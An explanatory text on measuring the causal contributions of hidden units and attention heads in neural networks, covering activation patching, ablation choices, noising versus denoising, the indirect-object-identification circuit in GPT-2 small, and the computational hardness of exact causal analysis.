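# Estimating the Causal Contributions of Hidden Units in Neural Networks, and When Exact Analysis Is Tractable

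## Hidden units as causes of a network's output

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It computes the output through layers of small units. Those between the input and the output are called hidden units, and each produces one number for each input. A hidden unit's causal contribution is how much a given output depends on that number. Estimating it means working out what the output would have been if the unit had produced a different number. Such estimates are part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. People use them to trace an error to its source inside a model, or to check whether a proposed explanation of the model's behaviour is true.

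### Units, logits and components

A unit's activation is the number it produces on a particular input. A typical unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. One of the simplest such functions is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and anyone could read each unit's share of the output off the weights.

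The final layer of a classifier or a language model produces a logit for every possible answer, a number that rises with the probability of that answer. Causal measurements need a single output score, often the difference between the logits of two answers. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After the words "The parents", their output score was the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". They paired this clean input, the one under study, with a counterfactual input, "The parent", which changes the correct verb to "is" and supplies a contrasting activation for every unit.

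Much of the evidence concerns parts of a network larger than one unit. A component is any part that an experimenter can change as a whole. In networks for images, hidden units are grouped into channels. The units in a channel apply the same weights at different places in the image, so the channel responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the stream as a shared communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the token's initial representation plus everything earlier components have added.

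The components that add to the stream are attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads from them to the stream. Saying that a head "attends to" a word means only that it gives the word's position a large weight. An MLP block works on each position separately and contains the hidden units in the strict sense. In the original transformer design, the block multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies ReLU to get the activations of its hidden units, and multiplies those by a second matrix to get what it adds back. Many newer models replace ReLU with smoother or gated functions.

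An MLP block runs at every token position, so each hidden unit has one activation per token. Arora and colleagues count the same unit at two positions as two items. When they held the rest of the MLP units at their average values, about 200 of these items were enough to reproduce nearly all of the agreement score. This suggests that looking for causes among individual units is workable, at least for a task this simple. However, a unit's role can't always be described with a single concept. Barez and colleagues describe many units as polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated, and affects behaviour connected with each of them.

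### A causal system with known equations

Claims about cause and effect have an unusually definite meaning in a neural network. The standard formal tool for them is the structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) proves that every feedforward network, where signals travel only from input towards output, corresponds to such a model. The units are the variables, and each unit's computation is its equation. In the words of a heading in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), "the compute graph is the causal graph", so nobody has to infer the causal structure from data.

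An intervention on a hidden unit, written do(h = v), replaces the unit's equation with a chosen value v. Everything downstream is then computed as before, using the new value. The chosen value might be zero or, in activation patching, the unit's activation on another input. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that the output is deterministic for a fixed input and a fixed intervention. Randomness enters only when the experimenter samples inputs or interventions.

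An experimenter can run the same neural network with and without an intervention and subtract the outputs, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same moment. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and set every variable in a network precisely. They add that in one obvious sense all the low-level causal facts are already known, since researchers can read the weights and equations. People still lack a summary of those facts that they can understand and use.

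A hidden unit's causal contribution is hard to summarize because units combine nonlinearly. One run of the network shows the effect of one replacement value for one input, with every other unit responding normally. The same replacement may have a different effect if another unit has changed, so effects measured one at a time may not add up to the effect of changing several units together. A complete account would have to consider sets of units, and a network with only 30 hidden units has more than a billion such sets.

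The causal question itself can also be underspecified. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines a causal query as any well-specified quantity about the network treated as a causal model. One of its examples is what the network would output if an experimenter forced an activation to a given value, which needs no further detail. Another is how much an attention head contributes to correct factual recall. To measure this, researchers must first choose the inputs, the output score and the value that replaces the head's normal activation. Two researchers can make different choices and get different numbers without either making a mistake.

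### Activity, sensitivity and contribution

Calling a unit "important" to an output can refer to at least three different quantities. Activity is the size of the unit's activation on the input. Sensitivity is the gradient of the output score with respect to that activation, or how fast the score changes as the activation changes slightly. Contribution, the causal quantity, is the part of the score that is due to the unit having its actual activation instead of a reference value, such as its activation on a counterfactual input. A unit's contribution is therefore defined only relative to a chosen reference.

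*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from neuroscience to explain how a hidden unit's activity differs from its contribution. A unit's receptive field is the input patterns that drive it, and its projective field is its effect on later parts of the network. The unit's contribution combines both fields, while its activation reflects only the receptive field.

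A unit can therefore be very active and still have no effect on the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe a tiny network in which one unit passes the input along unchanged and the next computes max(h − 1, 0), where h is the first unit's activation. When the input is 0.99, the first unit's activation is also 0.99, but the output is 0 because the activation is below the threshold of 1. Forcing the first unit to zero leaves the output at 0.

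The same paper includes a test on a real image classifier. For each of 100 photographs, the researchers took the ten channels with the highest activations, switched them off one by one, and recorded how far the logit of the top label fell. The correlation between a channel's activation and that fall was 0.07, so the size of the activation was almost useless for telling which of these channels mattered most. The correlation might be higher across the whole network, where many channels may have both low activations and little effect on the output.

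A hidden unit's activation also doesn't show whether the unit raises or lowers the network's output. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, but a strongly active unit can still lower the output score if the weights after it are negative. Melander and colleagues found that in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were at every layer they examined. They estimated the contributions from gradients, so the finding depends partly on how accurate those estimates are.

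Language models show a similar split. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied learned features, which are patterns of activation that a small auxiliary network extracts from a model. They gave each feature an input score, for how well the words that activate it match the words its weights favour, and an output score, for how much amplifying it raises the probability of those favoured words. One feature responded reliably to forms of the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. In the two Gemma 2 models they sampled, features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers, and features with high output scores were mostly in the last third. A low output score does not prove that a feature has no effect, because the score covers only one set of words after one neutral prompt, and an early feature may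 affect the output through later ones.

Removing a unit can also have little effect because of redundancy, where other units carry the same information and the network can still use it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports on a language model with a unit that separates function words (such as "the" and "of") from content words. Removing that unit's output barely changed the model's predictions. Removing the same distinction at once from all the units that carried it did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size.

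Sensitivity is also a poor stand-in for contribution. One reason is saturation, which *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates with an example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan. The function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Moving x from 0 to 2 therefore raises the output by 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Conversely, a unit whose activation equals its reference value contributes nothing, however steep the gradient.

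### The indirect-object-identification task

Much of the evidence on components in language models comes from one task in one small model. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The natural wrong answer is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, and is usually scored by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the score averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

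By intervening on attention heads, the researchers assembled a circuit, a subset of components that they proposed as responsible for the behaviour. It has 26 heads in seven groups, of which three come up again and again in later work:

- **Name Mover heads** operate at the last word of the prompt. They attend to the earlier names, mostly to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to into the output, which raises its logit.
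- **S-Inhibition heads** (the S stands for subject) come a few layers earlier. They attend to the second "John", and what they add to the residual stream reduces the Name Movers' attention to "John". When the researchers replaced this signal, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".
- **Backup Name Mover heads** do little of the copying in the intact model. They start to do it when the Name Movers are out of action.

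The researchers discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all the Name Movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the output score fell by only 5 per cent. That experiment alone would suggest that the Name Movers hardly matter, though in the intact model they do much of the copying.

The effects of heads in this task are also far from additive. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), the smallest set of heads in GPT-2 small that suffices for the task, at a threshold of 0.9, consists of three of the four S-Inhibition heads. The best single head scores 0.073, so no pair could exceed 0.146 if scores were additive, but the best pair scores 0.466.

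The published circuit consists of attention heads and leaves out hidden units in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP blocks in their main experiments. In a preliminary check, the model still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP block other than the first, but could not do it at all when they knocked out every block after the first. So the hidden units matter jointly, but their individual roles in IOI remained unknown.

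Researchers still use the task in 2026, partly because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the sentence templates vary in controlled ways. Using a published circuit also guards against a kind of cherry-picking. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the circuit as a test because other people had settled the role of each head before the work began. The task is also no longer limited to GPT-2 small, since *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends it to larger GPT-2 models and to LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

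### The running example

Even GPT-2 small is too big for anyone to check by hand. The running example is a network with three hidden units of interest, h1, h2 and h3, and the output score

y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3.

The first term adds two activations and caps the total at 1. An ordinary ReLU network can compute it, because min(1, s) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s). Each of the three units is a ReLU that returns its own non-negative input unchanged. A fourth unit computes r = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), and the output is y = 1 − r + 0.3 h3.

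| | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Counterfactual input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the clean input, h1 and h2 add up to 1.4, which the cap reduces to 1, and h3 adds another 0.3. The difference to explain between the two rows is 1.3.

The capped term is a variant of a network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje. In their version, both inputs equal 1, and setting either alone to zero leaves the output unchanged, although the output depends on the two together. The running example uses unequal activations, 1 and 0.4, so that a method can treat the two units differently.

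Methods for scoring units agree about h3 because it is simply added, so its effect doesn't depend on h1 or h2. They disagree about h1 and h2, which share a cap, because the credit each deserves depends on what a method assumes about the other. Some of this disagreement is approximation error, which an experimenter can detect by running the intervention. The rest would remain even if every calculation were exact, because the methods measure different quantities.

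## Choosing and running an intervention on one unit

Before intervening on a unit, an experimenter chooses the output score, the replacement value, the direction of the replacement and the token positions it covers. The experimenter then reruns the network with the replacement, records how much the score changes and averages the results over many inputs. Each of these four choices can change which units appear to matter.

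In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved value. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark. A sweep repeats this for every component of interest, usually starting with whole layers and narrowing down to attention heads or hidden units.

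### The output score

For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. The logits are close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so how much one component adds to the difference is largely independent of what the others add. Subtracting one logit from the other also cancels anything that raises both by the same amount. In the IOI task, for example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference between "Mary" and "John".

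The logit difference can still mislead, because it grows whether the right answer's logit rises or the wrong answer's falls. On a counterfactual prompt, the model starts out strongly favouring the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model may pull all the logits closer together, which looks like a partial recovery of the right answer. Checking the two logits separately shows how each one changed.

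A more serious problem with probabilities is that they saturate near 0 and 1. Adding 2 to a logit may raise an answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show how this can hide a component. GPT-2 small has two Negative Name Mover heads, which lower the logit of the correct name in IOI. On the altered prompts, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here meant below −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. They detected both heads when they measured effects by logit difference instead.

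Accuracy is an even coarser measure of an ablation's effect. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on simple sums and on copying words. The model got none of the sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5 per cent of the copying problems right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. The log probability of the right answer could fall on both tasks, since it averaged −7.44 on sums and −0.83 on copying. However, it hardly rises once the right answer is clearly the model's top choice.

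The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the whole output distribution has moved. It registers both helpful and harmful changes, but also changes unrelated to the task. Scores take little compute compared with running the model, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise recording several.

### The replacement value

Besides activation patching, an experimenter can use ablation, which replaces an activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Four choices are common:

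| Replacement | Value | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Needs no other data | May be far from anything the component normally produces |
| Mean | Average over a set of inputs | Keeps a typical size | May be a value that no input produces |
| Resampled | Activation on a random other input | A value the component really takes | Noisy, and may clash with the rest of the network |
| Counterfactual | Activation on a matched, contrasting input | Isolates one difference | Needs matched pairs, and misses whatever the two inputs share |

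*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for most components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument that setting a component to either zero or its mean takes the model too far from activations it could actually have. The case against zero is weaker for a single ReLU unit, which often outputs exactly zero on ordinary inputs. In small image classifiers, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that zeroing units did less harm than setting them to their means if the networks had been trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. With another training method, the better choice was less clear.

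Replacing a component's activation can reduce a network's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers needed, and only this effect reflects what the component was contributing. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive contradictory signals.

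To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage on average, which they call optimal ablation. For the median attention head or MLP block on IOI, this constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero, 33.0 per cent as much as the mean and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. The constant removes just as much information about the input as the other methods do, so they attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing. However, the experimenter has to fit a constant for every component.

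The choice of intervention also changes how components rank in importance. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from counterfactual values, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

A counterfactual value makes the intervention precise. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with the person, but misses any that prepare the model to name a country, since both prompts call for one. Some tasks have no suitable contrasting prompt. When one exists, it resembles the original prompt, so the replacement value may still carry useful information about the original.

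Adding random noise to the input removes the need for a matched prompt, but it can break the mechanism under study. On ordinary IOI prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the Name Mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the repeated name, the heads gave the two names weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the lost logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the repeated name with the other name, restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered all of it.

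Setting a unit to a value it naturally takes can still put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Suppose the natural pairs of activations for two units fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first unit's value from the point (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41r from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates can produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes, where each unit can take any of its values regardless of the other units' values.

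The unnatural part of the state affects the output only if later layers respond to it. Grant and colleagues also construct a small ReLU network in which it has a large effect. The network gives class A a positive score and class B a score of zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state makes the score positive, as if the experimenter had found what separates them. But in one of the two cases Grant and colleagues work through, the entire score comes from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class, so the intervention produces the expected output through a route the network never normally uses.

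### Noising and denoising

With a matched pair of inputs, the experimenter can patch in either direction. In noising, they run the network on the clean input and insert a unit's counterfactual activation to see what behaviour is lost. In denoising, they run the network on the counterfactual input and insert the unit's clean activation to see what behaviour is restored. Zero ablation resembles noising but needs no second input, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that grade other models' answers, suggests it when no contrasting pair is available.

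Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that noising and denoising can disagree. If an output requires both A and B (an AND gate), noising either one removes the output, so both appear important. Denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still in its counterfactual state. If either A or B is enough (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of the OR case for an idealized model. In that model, when several components each carry enough signal to flip a decision, patching in any one of them flips it, even if removing any one of them does not.

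A component is a stronger candidate if it is both sufficient and necessary. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a model that estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, from brightness measurements and an image. They measured how well predicted redshifts matched true ones with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. Giving the model another galaxy's image lowered R² from 0.931 to −0.13. Restoring only the contribution of the first of the model's 12 blocks returned R² to 0.931, and corrupting only that contribution in a clean run lowered it to −0.11. No other block was both sufficient and necessary on its own.

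### What each direction measures

The difference between noising and denoising has an exact form. Let Y(x, u) be the output score when the network runs on input x while the unit holds its activation from input u. With c for the clean input and k for the counterfactual one, there are four possible runs:

- Y(c, c) is the ordinary clean run.
- Y(c, k) is the noised run, with only the unit in its counterfactual state.
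- Y(k, c) is the denoised run, with only the unit in its clean state.
- Y(k, k) is the ordinary counterfactual run.

Noising measures the natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k). Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k). Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction effect:

INT = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k) − Y(k, c) + Y(k, k)

Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction (INT) is the part of the unit's effect that depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the clean or the counterfactual input. All units share the two ordinary runs, so measuring all three quantities takes two extra runs per unit for each pair of inputs.

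In the running example, y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, with clean activations of 1, 0.4 and 1 and counterfactual activations of 0. The four runs give:

| Unit | Y(c, c) | Y(c, k) | Y(k, c) | Y(k, k) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| h2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| h3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Noising h2 does not change the score, because h1 alone reaches the cap of 1. Denoising h2 raises the score by 0.4, because h1 is then 0 and the sum stays below the cap. The interaction of −0.4 is the amount by which h1 + h2 exceeds the cap. A better output score would not remove this difference between noising and denoising, because the saturation is inside the network. For h3, noising and denoising give the same effect.

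The names come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the paths it takes. Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect (NIE) matches what denoising measures, so some papers use "NIE" for the quantity called PIE here.

### How large the interaction is in practice

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show what controls the size of INT in a transformer. Let δ_M be the change in a component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses the component on its way to later layers. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output score. If Ψ is smooth, then

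|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ‖

The last factor is the greatest curvature of Ψ over the region between the four runs. We can move the component and its bypass one at a time, in either order, from their counterfactual states to their clean ones. The PIE is the effect of moving the component first, and the NIE is the effect of moving it after the bypass. The two differ only if moving the bypass changes the slope of the score along the component's path, so the bound depends on curvature, which measures how fast a slope changes.

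INT is therefore zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the score simply add. This is true even for functions with sharp corners, such as the cap in the running example, where the curvature bound does not apply. These zero cases also explain why INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair tested in 99 of 129 networks built with Tracr. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights and stores each variable separately. Researchers often evaluate methods on compiled networks, so they may miss a difficulty that arises in trained models.

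In trained models, how much NIE and PIE disagree depends heavily on the pair of prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all of GPT-2 small's attention heads by each measure. The rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the counterfactual prompt changes one word between singular and plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, it fell as low as 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. A study that reports only one direction may therefore rank the heads very differently from a study that reports the other.

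The next table shows some of the heads included in the figure of 0.509. Effects are in units of logit difference, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. Each head's rank among all 144 is in brackets. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role in IOI | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
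| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |

Ranking by NIE understates the contribution of heads such as L9H9, which add less when the rest of the network is also processing the clean prompt. Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

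Switching to PIE doesn't solve the problem. Nine of the 26 heads in the published circuit help detect that a name has occurred twice. NIE ranks all nine in its top 26, but PIE ranks only one of them that high. Restoring just one of these heads has almost no effect because the counterfactual prompt contains no repeated name, and each head matters only when the heads it works with are also processing the clean prompt.

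Choosing prompts that make INT small does not solve the problem either. With swapped names, the NIE and PIE rankings nearly match, but four of those nine heads then fall outside the top 26 by NIE. Reporting both NIE and PIE, with INT as the difference, shows both kinds of head, but it requires a real counterfactual input. Mean ablation defines neither PIE nor INT, because no input produces the mean activation, so there is no counterfactual run for the rest of the network.

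### Total and direct effects

The NIE includes every route by which a change in the unit reaches the output. McGrath and colleagues call this the unit's total effect, the change in the output when everything downstream is allowed to change too. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component stays at its original value, so that the unit affects the output only through its own connection to it. Mediation analysts instead use "total effect" for the effect of changing the whole input, which is 1.3 in the running example.

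In that example, h1 and h2 reach y only through the fourth unit, r, which applies the cap. Holding r fixed blocks their influence on y, so their direct effects are zero, even though h1 has a total effect of 0.6. The unit h3 feeds the output directly, and its direct and total effects are both 0.3.

Direct effects take little computation in a transformer. Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can multiply the change in one component's output by the matrix that turns the stream into logits. A normalization step before that matrix divides the stream by its overall size, but McGrath and colleagues hold the divisor at its value from the original run, which keeps the calculation linear.

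Researchers compared each layer's direct effect on the output with its total effect, measured by ablation, in a seven-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. For most prompts and layers the direct effect was larger, because later layers partly compensated for the ablated one. The researchers had expected the total effect to be larger, since removing a layer's output should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so a direct measure alone would have missed them. Path patching isolates a particular route by letting a replacement reach only one chosen downstream component.

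### Positions, hooks and averaging

A component at an earlier token position can affect the next word only through attention heads, which carry its signal to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Patching one position at a time can therefore show where information is at a given depth, while patching all positions measures a component's joint effect across the prompt. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses patching by position to study addition. After each layer, it overwrites the residual stream, either at the last token or at all the earlier ones, with values from a different sum. A patch counts as successful only if the model then gives the other sum's answer.

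Which heads patching detects also depends on which tokens differ between the two prompts. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the second mention of the subject in IOI, patching detected at most one of the three Name Mover heads. When they altered the first mention of each name, almost every method they tried detected all three. Changing the second mention mostly traces how the model selects the correct name, while changing the names themselves also traces where it processes their identity.

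The replacement must also go into the right place inside a component. Programmers usually insert it with a hook, a function that intercepts a value while the network is running. GPT-2 small's attention block joins the outputs of 12 heads, z₁ to z₁₂, into a list of 768 numbers, 64 from each head. It then multiplies the list by a projection matrix. If W₁ to W₁₂ are the parts of the matrix that apply to each head, the block returns

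z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z₁₂W₁₂

Ablating the first head means setting z₁ to zero before the projection, which removes exactly z₁W₁. A hook on the block's returned output acts too late, because the projection has already mixed contributions from all 12 heads into each number. Zeroing the first 64 numbers of that output removes a slice of every head's contribution and leaves most of the first head's in place.

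Huang found this error in an existing program and compared the program's results with those of the correct version on the word-copying task. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their five most important heads. The same mistake is possible with hidden units, because a unit's activation in an MLP block exists only between the two matrices, and the block's output mixes the contributions of all its units.

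A standard check is to patch a component with its own activation, which should change nothing. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a difference of 0.0. The check catches mistakes in saving and inserting values, but not a misplaced hook, because overwriting any value with itself changes nothing. Huang's tests also confirm that the hook changes only the chosen head's part of the projection's input. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also patches heads before the projection, and lets all other heads, positions and MLP blocks run unmodified.

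The last step is to average the measurement over many input pairs. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* keeps only pairs in which the unmodified model answers both prompts correctly, so that its ordinary errors don't distort the result. To compare tasks, Zhang and Nanda divide each denoising effect by the gap between the clean and counterfactual scores, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In the running example the gap is 1.3, so the PIE of h1 becomes 0.77.

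An average effect can hide large variation across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs was larger than its average. Random replacement values add more noise, which is why McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts. To compare a head's effect under two conditions, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one random value for each head and uses it in both, so that different draws cannot create an apparent difference between the conditions.

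## Which exact questions can be computed

Measuring exactly how one hidden unit affects the output on one input takes only one run of the network beyond the ordinary one. Doing this for 10,000 units on 1,000 inputs takes about 10 million runs. That may be a lot for a large model, but the number of runs only doubles when the number of units or inputs doubles.

The computation required can grow much faster when a question covers too many cases to list. For example, an average over all possible inputs to a network with 100 binary inputs covers about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. Finding the smallest set of units that produces a behaviour is similar, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of units. A guarantee that a unit never matters must also hold for inputs that nobody has tried.

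A problem can have a huge number of cases and still be easy to solve. There are exponentially many ways to connect a group of towns by cable, but simple algorithms quickly find the one that uses the least cable. Computational complexity theory studies which problems have shortcuts like this and which probably have none.

### Complexity classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is tractable if such an algorithm exists. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is not polynomial, because every additional unit doubles the work. Five classes of problem matter most here:

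| Class | What belongs to it | Example with hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm answers | Does removing this unit change the output on this input? |
| NP | Questions where a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check | Are there ten units whose joint removal changes the output on this input? |
| coNP | Questions where a "no" has a short proof that is quick to check | Does the output on this input survive the removal of any ten units? |
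| #P | Counts of the short proofs for an NP question | How many sets of ten units change the output when removed? |
| Σ₂ᵖ | Questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" | Is there a circuit of 100 units that matches the network on every input? |

For the NP example, the short proof is a list of ten units, which anyone can check with one run. For problems in Σ₂ᵖ, a class in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even checking a proposed answer can be hard, because the checker must consider every input. Π₂ᵖ is the complementary class, with questions of the form "does every case have a choice that works?"

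A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The endings "-hard" and "-complete" work the same way for the other classes. Calling NP-hard problems intractable assumes the standard conjecture that P and NP are different.

The usual way to prove that a problem is hard is a reduction, a quick translation of a known hard problem into the new one. Any fast method for the new problem would then also solve the old one quickly.

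### A logical formula inside a hidden unit

The standard hard problem is satisfiability. Given a logical formula with variables that can be true or false, is there any assignment of values that makes the whole formula true? A small example is

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂)

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when every clause is. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU network can compute the formula using one hidden unit per clause and one more to combine them:

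u₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

u₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h = ReLU(1 − u₁ − u₂)

The unit u₁ outputs 1 only if the first clause is false, which happens when all three variables are 0. The unit u₂ outputs 1 only if the second clause is false, which happens when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. The unit h outputs 1 if both clauses are true. The network's output is y = h.

| Inputs x₁x₂x₃ | u₁ | u₂ | h |
|---|---|---|---|
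| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110, 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zero-ablating h lowers the output by 1 on the five inputs that satisfy the formula and does not change it on the other three. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the average effect is 5/8, which is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula.

The same construction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with m + 1 hidden units. Multiplying the average effect of h by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. Counting these is #P-complete, so computing a unit's exact average effect over all inputs is #P-hard. Deciding whether the average is above zero is NP-hard, because this is true exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Proving that h has no effect on any input is coNP-hard.

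The difficulty doesn't come from missing information, since every weight is visible, but from having to summarize an exponential number of inputs.

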